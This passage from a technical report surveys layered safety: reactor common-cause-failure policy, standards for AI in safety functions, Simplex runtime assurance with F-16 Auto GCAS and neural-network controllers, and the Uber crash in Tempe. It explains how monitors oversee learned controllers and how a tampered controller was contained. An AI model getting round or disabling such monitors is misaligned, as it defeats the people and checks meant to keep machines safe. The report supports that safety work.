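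Suppliers of more integrated systems build in diverse hardware and software and have outside bodies certify the result. This can make the defence against shared faults more explicit than in an air-gapped plant, where buyers tend to assume that two suppliers will make different mistakes. However, certification covers the product but not how the plant uses it. The 61508 Association warns that one person or team may design, modify and maintain both the control and shutdown systems, and it prefers separate engineers, documents and test procedures. It also finds that the risk from cyberattacks grows with integration, and that a shared workstation is a problem when the two systems are in separate security zones.

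In 2017, intruders in the network of a Saudi petrochemical plant reached its safety controllers and tried to reprogram them with malware now called Triton. The controllers were separate machines, but the plant had not isolated their network well enough, so the intruders could reach the shutdown system from the plant's ordinary computers.

### Graded diversity in nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor also has a protection system, separate from its ordinary controls, that shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. The system has several redundant channels so that one broken part cannot disable it. This redundancy offers less protection when the channels are computerized, because identical channels run identical software and one programming error can disable them all, which is called a common-cause failure. Concern about common-cause failures in protection systems dates to the mid-1960s,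 according to *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), a proposal from the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC began to receive applications for digital protection systems in the 1970s. Older analogue electronics raised less concern, because they have no software and cannot combine as many functions in one device.

The NRC set its policy in 1993, when the commissioners approved a modified version of a staff paper, SECY-93-087. An applicant had to suppose that the digital system suffered a common-cause failure during each accident in the plant's safety analysis and work out the consequences with realistic assumptions. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one. This backup had to be unlikely to suffer the same failure, but it did not have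 to meet the full standard for safety equipment. The control room also needed independent displays and manual controls for the most critical functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core.

This policy did not consider how much a particular failure mattered. The staff's review guidance gradually began to do so, and by revision 8 an applicant could use a simpler assessment, or none, for systems of low safety significance. But for the most important systems, the 1993 wording still required a diverse means whenever a common failure could disable a safety function, even if the resulting risk was tiny. Dorman proposed letting applicants argue from risk for these systems too, on the grounds that digital design and risk analysis had both matured.

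The commissioners approved the proposal, SECY-22-0076, with edits in May 2023. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) gives the new text. The applicant must still examine each possible common-cause failure, but may now show that the plant can reasonably prevent or mitigate it, or that the failure does not contribute significantly to risk. The more significant the failure, the stronger the technical justification must be. If a failure is significant and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate, the plant must still have a diverse means, which an operator can provide by hand if there is enough time.

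Dorman's proposal does not let an applicant obtain approval for a highly safety-significant system by arguing that good design has made a common-cause failure improbable, because the NRC's staff did not think anyone had enough experience to estimate that probability. Existing risk models also lack the detail to compare one digital design technique with another. Instead, the staff expected applicants to assume a deliberately high probability of failure and calculate how much the risk of core damage would rise. Suppose a reactor needs some function once in 1,000 years and the analyst assumes that the digital system fails on 1 demand in 100. The system would then fail when needed once in 100,000 years, and the reviewer can judge whether this is acceptable given the plant's other defences. The applicant may not use better software testing to justify replacing the 1 in 100 with 1 in 10,000.

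The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, also wanted to apply risk arguments to the independent displays and controls in the control room. Dorman's staff refused because, without those displays and controls, nobody could operate the critical functions by hand after the digital system failed. The commissioners' final text keeps the requirement but lets an applicant propose another approach if the design is comparably safe.

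An advisory committee to the NRC had called the risk-informed approach reasonable, but wanted the Commission to make clear that the rest of the 1993 policy still applied. Veil confirms that it does. The staff then updated its review guidance in revision 9 of NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (May 2024). A commenter wanted to restrict the guidance to safety-related equipment, but the staff disagreed because the commissioners had written the policy for digital instrumentation and control systems in general.

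The reactor policy thus requires less diversity where a shared failure would do little harm, and does not rely on claims that such a failure is rare. This seems a sensible precedent for AI and other technologies whose failure rates nobody can yet estimate.

### Can an extra safeguard make a plant less safe?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can reduce safety. He wrote mainly about guards at nuclear sites but drew on accidents with reactors and other technology. An added safeguard can itself cause an accident. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a zirconium plate installed as a safety measure broke loose and blocked coolant, and part of the core melted. People may also work less carefully when they know someone else is checking, or take greater risks because they feel protected. Adding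 guards also carries the risk that a new recruit might help thieves from the inside.

A layers-of-protection calculation omits these effects because it treats the controller's failure rate as unchanged when engineers add a shutdown system. In the vessel example, operators who trust the shutdown system might run the reaction at a higher pressure or put off repairing the controller.

One reply is that such effects would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. A shutdown system that fails on 0.5% of demands reduces accidents by a factor of 200, so the plant would be worse off with it only if dangerous controller failures became more than 200 times as frequent. If 5% of controller failures also disable the shutdown system, the benefit shrinks to a factor of about 18, and careless operation could more plausibly cancel it. But the plant would miss its target long before either point, because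 doubling the rate of controller failures doubles the rate of accidents.

Engineers can also limit the harm that a safeguard does. A shutdown system that can only close a valve has fewer ways of causing an accident than an armed guard, and designers can analyse most of them in advance. Rules on false shutdowns and bypasses address some of the others. But the Fermi plate was also a simple device, so simplicity does not guarantee safety. Sagan's cases give a reason to examine a new safeguard as a possible cause of accidents, and to watch whether people change their behaviour once they have it. They do not show how often redundancy does more harm than good, and Sagan did not claim that it always fails.

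### AI and functional safety standards

Functional safety standards assume that engineers write a specification and build software to match it. A neural network learns its behaviour from data instead, and often nobody can fully explain its decisions. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, therefore describes a gap between how developers make AI and what conventional safety practice requires them to demonstrate. Developers who want to use AI in a safety system will need other arguments that it is safe.

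In January 2024, the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report on this problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which gives guidance but sets no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopts the report's text unchanged. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology with existing safety standards. For class II, they can do so by adding other methods to those standards. For class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. Deep learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III.

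How much this matters depends on the AI's role, which TR 5469 divides into usage levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but without automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Only a tool for developing a safety function that can make automatic decisions |
| B2 | Only a development tool, with no automatic decisions by the function |
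| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

At level D, engineers can apply existing risk-reduction concepts to any class of AI, including class III. A designer who separates a neural network from the safety function can therefore avoid the hardest problem, which is proving that the network is safe. Level D is also the only level in the example classification that allows the AI to keep learning during operation.

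A learned controller for the vessel can fall under level C rather than level D even if the shutdown system is separate, because TR 5469 gives AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C. If the new controller failed dangerously once a year instead of 0.2 times a year, the shutdown system could fail on no more than 0.001 of demands, which is the boundary between safety integrity levels 2 and 3. The company would then need a more reliable shutdown system, even though the AI has no safety role.

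For AI that does act on the equipment, an architecture that tolerates the AI's failures is preferable, under the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, to one that relies only on making the AI better. One option is a non-AI backup, such as a simpler controller or switching off the power, and a monitor that activates it when needed. The monitor may itself contain AI, but the designer must then consider how independent it is of the AI it monitors. Another option is a non-AI supervision function that keeps the AI's output within safe bounds.

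Such bounds can be hard to choose. If they are too tight, the AI does little more than follow the limiter, and the benefit of using it disappears. A fixed limit on the output may also be inadequate for equipment that responds slowly. Pressure in the vessel may keep rising after the feed valve closes, so the supervisor has to step in while it can still bring the vessel to a safe state.

TR 5469 also considers redundant neural networks that differ in their training data, developers, sensors or hardware. It allows designers to argue that such networks have no common-cause failures if testing and simulation support this. The NRC's staff would not accept a comparable claim about the likelihood of failure in important reactor systems, where the software is usually far easier to analyse than a neural network. The NRC staff's position looks better founded, because simulations cover only the situations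 that someone thought to include, and the same people may have chosen the training data.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises how TR 5469 describes AI. The report describes an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for example to make a prediction. In this description, the algorithm is fairly conventional software, which engineers can often check by existing methods. Ladkin contrasts this with adaptive flight control, which NASA tested on an MD-11 airliner and a modified F-15 fighter. In those aircraft, a neural network was part of the controller, and its output helped determine the commands to the engines or control surfaces. A wrong command could directly cause harm. Ladkin concludes that the report's architecture does not fit these systems and that its considerations do not apply to them as written. This mismatch matters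 outside standards committees because courts may treat even non-binding guidance as evidence of accepted practice.

The objection applies more to the report's method for assessing AI than to its advice on supervision. Ladkin himself puts any safety function for an adaptive controller between the controller and the equipment it commands, which is where a supervisor without AI would go. Designing that supervisor requires knowledge of which states of the aircraft or plant are dangerous, but not a correct account of how the controller works inside.

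ISO and the IEC have been preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to go beyond guidance and set requirements. It was still in draft in 2025.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners in Australia, Britain and other allied countries published more direct advice for plant operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies want operators to keep people responsible for safety and to plan for AI failures so that these do not stop critical operations. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. In TR 5469's terms, this advice would still allow a language model to help run a plant (level C or D), but not to decide when to shut it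 down (level A1).

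## Aircraft: a simple controller that can overrule a learned one

A shutdown system makes a chemical vessel safe by closing a valve and keeping it closed. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, since cutting its power or freezing its controls could cause a crash. If a monitor takes control away from the pilot or autopilot, something else has to fly the aircraft. Engineers therefore pair a complex controller they cannot fully verify with a simple one they can, and add a monitor that switches to the simple controller while the aircraft can still recover. This approach is called runtime assurance, and its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s. American F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. Researchers are now testing versions in which a neural network takes the pilot's place.

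### The Simplex architecture

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the standard design. An advanced controller normally runs the machine. Its designers choose it for performance, such as manoeuvrability or fuel economy, and it may contain machine learning or undiscovered bugs. A baseline controller, or backup, can do little except keep the machine safe, but engineers have verified it in advance. The monitor, also verified, operates a switch that sends one controller's commands to the motors or control surfaces. In an aircraft, each cycle runs as follows:

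1. The advanced controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where the aircraft could be by the time of the next check.
3. If the backup could still save the aircraft from there, the switch passes the proposed command on.
4. If not, the switch passes on the backup's commands instead.

Designers must also decide when to return control to the advanced controller. If the system does this as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Many systems therefore keep the backup in control until the aircraft has a comfortable safety margin or a person has reset the system.

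The main advantage of Simplex is that engineers have much less to prove. Commercial aviation limits the probability of a catastrophic failure to about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the strict end of safety integrity level 4, and nobody can demonstrate this for a large neural network. With Simplex, the proof covers only the monitor, the backup and the switch, and it remains valid when someone retrains the network. However, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) warns that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

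A vehicle with several controllers may need several monitors that act together. Phan and colleagues studied a small rover that must never run out of power. When its battery runs low, the backup mission planner sends it to the last charging station it visited. But the advanced navigation controller may take a route that uses too much energy, so navigation must switch to its own backup at the same time. Monitors that each checked one controller independently would not have guaranteed that the rover reached the station.

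### When the backup must take over

A monitor that waited until a limit was broken would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. The monitor therefore has to distinguish the states that satisfy the constraint now from the recoverable region, the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep satisfying it.

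In symbols, let x be the state of the aircraft, including its position and speed, and let C be the set of allowed states. Let φ(t; x) be the state that the aircraft reaches after the backup has flown it for a time t, starting from x. The recoverable region is

R = {x : φ(t; x) is in C for every t ≥ 0}.

R depends on the backup. A stronger or quicker backup makes the region larger and leaves the advanced controller more freedom.

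Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it also has to look ahead. Phan and colleagues give a two-part test for a monitor that decides every s seconds. The advanced controller may continue only if every state it could reach within the next s seconds is allowed, and every state it could reach at the end of that time is in R. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while it can still succeed.

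Engineers can calculate R in advance and store it, which makes the check in flight fast. For complicated machines, this calculation may be impossible or may produce a region much smaller than the real one. The alternative is to simulate the backup's manoeuvre during the flight and check whether it ends safely. If the manoeuvre ends in a state the backup can maintain, such as a car being parked or an aircraft circling at a safe height, a simulation of a few seconds can show that the machine will stay safe indefinitely. But predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run.

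### The last safe height

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at v = 100 m/s towards flat ground. The backup takes τ = 0.5 s to respond and then pulls up with a constant upward acceleration of a = 40 m/s². During the delay, the aircraft loses vτ in height, and stopping the descent takes another v²/(2a). The last safe height is therefore

H = vτ + v²/(2a) = 50 + 125 = 175 m.

At 175 m the aircraft just misses the ground, provided that every number is right. If the wings are wet or heavily loaded and the pull-up reaches only 30 m/s², an aircraft that starts its recovery at 175 m hits the ground while still sinking at 50 m/s. The threshold has to allow for such errors:

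| Assumption | Height at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| All values exact | 175 m |
| The monitor checks only every 0.1 s | 185 m |
| The true sink rate is 5% higher than measured | 190 m |
| The altimeter reads up to 20 m too high | 195 m |
| The pull-up reaches only 30 m/s² | 217 m |
| All four errors together | 267 m |

These allowances cause false interventions. Suppose a pilot on a low-level run intends to start pulling up at 230 m. If the instruments are accurate and the aircraft responds fully, this leaves 55 m to spare, but a monitor set to 267 m will take the controls first. The monitor cannot distinguish this flight from one in which all four errors are present. Better sensors or a more reliable pull-up would reduce the problem, but lowering the threshold alone would prevent false interventions only by making late ones more likely.

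### Auto GCAS on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

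Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and makes a nominal 5-g pull until it is clear of the ground, according to an article from the Air Force Reserve Command. The terrain profile includes a safety buffer. Subtracting gravity from the 5-g pull leaves an upward acceleration of about 4 g, or 39 m/s², close to the figure in the worked example. The system has only this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training.

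Hobbs and colleagues summarise its designers' priorities, in order, as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

This order makes sense because a system can't protect pilots who have turned it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do that. In a 1995 study of what pilots would tolerate, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the worked example, 1.5 seconds is 150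 m, so the limit would be 325 m. The threshold of 267 m is within that limit, but adding another 100 m for errors in the terrain map would exceed it.

The off switch would be a serious flaw if the pilot were an adversary. Anderson's reference monitor had to be tamper-proof because the programs it checked might be hostile. An F-16 pilot who is unconscious or disoriented does not want to hit the ground, so letting him turn the monitor off reduces protection only slightly and gains his trust. This reasoning does not apply to a learned controller, which should have no access to the switch.

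According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system (Auto GCAS) has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is the latest official count, but it may be old. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) already gave 11 aircraft, but quoted 15 documented cases of someone who is alive because of the system. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these.

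The count shows that the method works outside the laboratory, especially in cases where the pilot was unconscious and nobody else could fly the aircraft. It does not give a failure rate, because it omits false recoveries and crashes that the system did not prevent. Other operators have found the evidence persuasive. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the F-35 received the system in 2019 and that the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

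### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the whole command, even when a small correction would be enough. A car whose safety system could only brake at full force would be unpleasant to ride in, and abrupt switching also wears out machinery. A safety filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the main controller's command.

The usual tool is a control-barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The rule is that the closer the aircraft is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the edge it may not move outwards at all. If F(x, u) describes how the state changes under a command u, then h changes at the rate ∇h(x)·F(x, u), and the filter requires

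∇h(x)·F(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant that sets how quickly the aircraft may use up its margin. Among the commands that satisfy this condition and that the aircraft can carry out, the filter chooses the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², where u_des is the command that the controller proposed. If the proposed command is already acceptable, the filter leaves it alone.

For the sinking aircraft, ignoring the delay, let z be the height and u the upward acceleration, up to a maximum of a. A suitable barrier function is the height left over after a full pull-up,

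h = z − v²/(2a).

Since z falls at the rate v and the pull-up reduces v at the rate u, h changes at the rate −v + vu/a. Putting this into the condition gives

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

With v = 100 m/s, a = 40 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the filter requires no upward acceleration at a height of 225 m, where h is 100 m. If the aircraft is still sinking at 100 m/s at 175 m, the filter requires at least 20 m/s², and at 125 m it requires the full 40 m/s². A switch with the same information and no delay would not act until 125 m, then would apply the full pull-up at once.

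The gentler intervention therefore begins earlier, which may annoy a pilot who intended to recover later. A larger α delays it but makes it more abrupt. A filter also needs more computing power than a switch, and finding a valid h is hard for a complicated machine. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an older aircraft may lack the processing power for the best solution, and that people trust a manoeuvre they recognise. For the F-16, one fixed pull-up is probably the better choice, while a robot that often works close to its limits would benefit more from a filter.

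### Learned controllers in flight

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. From December 2022, it flew with learned controllers in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, and the aircraft's own systems could return control to them if it exceeded preset limits. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That is encouraging about the controllers, but it also means the dogfights did little to show whether the backup works.

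Other work uses the learned system to avoid the danger. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes Have Remy, a project that aims to use AI to evade surface-to-air missiles much as Auto GCAS avoids the ground. In February 2026, the American aerospace engineers' society relayed a report that AI aboard an experimental fighter had evaded a simulated missile (AIAA, 2026). If such a system took the controls by itself, the backup would be an unverified component, and the Simplex guarantee, which depends on a verified backup, would not apply.

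The standard practice ASTM F3269 gives civil developers a way to demonstrate runtime assurance to a regulator. Its first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a later one extended it to aircraft systems more generally. Under the standard, the developer surrounds a function too complex for ordinary certification with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The developer must assure these added parts, but not the complex function, to the level the hazard requires. The developer must also define the limits at which the monitor acts and show that recovery begins early enough.

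### Neural networks under Simplex in the laboratory

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used neural networks to control two laboratory machines. In each, a hypervisor (a program that divides a computer between virtual machines) ran two isolated virtual machines on one chip. One virtual machine held the network and ordinary Linux software, which the designers treated as untrustworthy. The other held the monitor and the backup controller, and only it could command the motors.

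The first machine was a pendulum that has to be balanced upright on a rotating arm. Nesti and colleagues approximated the recoverable region by an ellipsoid,

xᵀPx < 1,

where x contains the two angles and their speeds and P is a matrix that they calculated from a model of the pendulum. The value of xᵀPx serves as an index of instability. The backup takes over when it reaches 1 and keeps control until it falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup brought it back. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. This matters because the slowest measured cycle took 3.976 milliseconds out of the 4 available.

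The monitor did not predict the pendulum's state one step ahead, so a single bad command could in principle have carried the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they omitted the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. The problem never occurred in their tests. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no state at the ellipsoid's edge from which the backup failed, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

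The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. As an obstacle came closer, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The rover stayed clear of the wall when the experimenters commanded it to drive straight ahead at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it completed the course without a collision.

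These demonstrations cover only a handful of runs and do not give a failure rate. They do show that the monitor can work without information about how the network works, since it handled a push, a box and tampered commands in the same way. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller than the front ones to avoid constant false stops. They relied on the network's normal limit of 1 m/s to keep the rover safe, which made the safety constraint partly dependent on the component it was meant to limit. The attack removed that speed limit.

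### Letting the monitor use the learned component's output

Simplex designers usually don't let the monitor use anything the learned component produces. This keeps the component's mistakes out of the monitor, but may also leave it with too little information to assess the danger. For example, the monitor in Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars, detects obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm and stops the car if the driving system has missed one. Below a certain speed, the designers can prove that the car will stop in time. But the monitor has no information about where the lanes are, so it also stops the car for objects in the next lane.

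Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the monitor use the lane boundaries that the neural network has detected. The monitor still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane. To decide which learned outputs are permissible, they draw a graph of how the driving functions depend on one another and compare each function with the obstacle detector that the monitor is there to check:

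- The monitor may use an *independent* function, meaning one that neither feeds the obstacle detector nor receives anything from it. They put lane detection in this group.
- It may not use an *upstream* function, which feeds the obstacle detector. A fault there could hide an obstacle from the driving system and mislead the monitor at the same time.
- They exclude *downstream* functions, which use the obstacle detector's results, because the connection would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

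The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either still or moving away from the car. Under these conditions, as in Perception Simplex, a failure of obstacle detection alone cannot cause a collision. The guarantee does not cover lane detection failures.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination. They made the driving system miss a parked obstacle and compared the outcomes:

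| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither design with a monitor completed the route when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, because the test ended once the car had stopped. Another part of Synergistic Simplex is meant to help in such cases by giving the planner a chance to revise an unsafe plan before the monitor brakes. The monitor sends the planner the constraint that its plan violates, checks the new plan, and brakes if that plan is still unsafe. In a different simulator, this allowed the car to finish 29 of 39 runs. Sending information from the monitor to the planner poses little risk, because the monitor checks the resulting plan.

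Using learned lane boundaries is riskier. Suppose that lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes an accident directly, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so without a monitor, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. Bansal and colleagues calculate the probability of an accident as f₁ for Perception Simplex and

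f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

for Synergistic Simplex. They call the increase marginal, but its size depends on the values. If f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.56, compared with 0.92 for the network alone. How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together, which the experiments could not reveal because they assumed correct lane detection throughout.

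The definition of independence is also weaker than it sounds, because it rules out a path from one function to the other but not a common source. In the tested system, one neural network produces both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Glare or an unfamiliar road surface might corrupt both at once, and the guarantee would then fail when it was most needed. Bansal and colleagues compare their reliance on lane detection to the usual assumption that the brakes work. That comparison is generous, because engineers can inspect and test brakes far more thoroughly than a learned lane detector.

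Synergistic Simplex shows that strict separation is not always necessary, since a monitor can use information from the learned component and still keep its guarantee against one specified failure. The design would be more convincing if the lane boundaries came from a separately trained network or a stored map, or if the monitor braked for everything nearby whenever the lane estimate looked doubtful.

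### What the backup still shares

Even a strictly separated Simplex system depends on accurate measurements. In the rover, the network steered by the same three lidar distances that the monitor used to judge danger, so if the lidar had missed a glass door, neither would have detected it. A wrong measurement can also make the backup itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and will not activate after certain failures, which prevents a false recovery but leaves the pilot without the system's protection.

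Taiwan's air force may have met a similar problem. In January 2026, one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea on a training flight. The fleet did not yet have Auto GCAS, and lawmakers pressed for faster installation, which the air force expects to finish before the end of 2028. The air force said in Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) that a computer failure could have caused the crash. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against assuming that Auto GCAS would have saved the pilot. Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

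The model of the dynamics, which describes how the machine moves, is easier to overlook because it is not a physical part. Engineers use it to calculate the recoverable region, and often to train the learned controller in simulation, as Nesti and colleagues did for the pendulum. If the model overestimates the force of a pull-up, the controller will dive too low and the monitor will wait too long to intervene. Designers can calculate the region for a range of plausible models instead of one, but the region will then be smaller and the monitor will make more false interventions.

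Both controllers also act through the same switch and the same control surfaces. If the switch sticks in the advanced controller's position, even a perfect monitor and backup are useless. Duplicating the control surfaces is rarely practical, but the switch is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely, unlike a neural network or the accuracy of the sensor readings.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones that use large pretrained models. A monitor on an F-16 needs only height and terrain data to detect that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. On a street, a vehicle's monitor may have to identify pedestrians and the direction they are walking, and the best available source for that information is often another learned model. Zheng and colleagues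 want such models to report their uncertainty so that the monitor does not treat an uncertain estimate as a reliable measurement.

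## Self-driving cars: a second system for emergency braking

A car, unlike an aircraft, can usually reach a safe state by stopping, so its backup system needs to control little more than the brakes. The hard part is deciding when to brake, because a car that stops sharply for a plastic bag may be hit from behind. Some developers add a second system that independently detects imminent collisions and can brake regardless of what the main driving system has planned. The Volvo that Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018 had such a system from the factory, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

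### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour (mph), with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recordings. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

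| Seconds before impact | How the driving system classified the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
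| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; the system held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

The car's radar and lidar had detected the woman in good time, and the system reported no faults, but the software did not predict her path correctly. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, often a stationary one. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it had tracked someone steadily and classified them as a pedestrian throughout,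 and it never classified her as one.

### The limits on braking

Uber defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The tyres had enough grip to brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator at the start of the delay. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it alerted the operator and slowed gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might make the car manoeuvre violently.

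The limit on how fast braking could build up mattered more than the delay. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the point of impact. At 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was more time than remained. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to only about 35 mph, while the build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber allowed after the crash would have reduced it to about 24 mph.

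### The Volvo's own brakes

Volvo's factory system, City Safety, used its own radar and camera to warn the driver of a collision and then brake. It could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, almost exactly the speed of the car in Tempe. It worked normally when a person drove. Both companies said it could not run alongside Uber's system because the two radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands.

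These were real engineering problems, whereas AECL had judged that the Therac-25 did not need its predecessor's interlocks. But the result was similar, because Uber's software did not brake as readily or as hard as the system it replaced. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety without replacing all of its capabilities.

Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of the crash, varying the woman's walking speed and the angle of her path. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking steadily in a straight line. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the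 scenario on a closed track with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

In the simulation, City Safety began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. So City Safety's advantage was mainly that it was free to brake hard at once, while Uber had restricted its own software to avoid false alarms.

### The safety driver as a monitor

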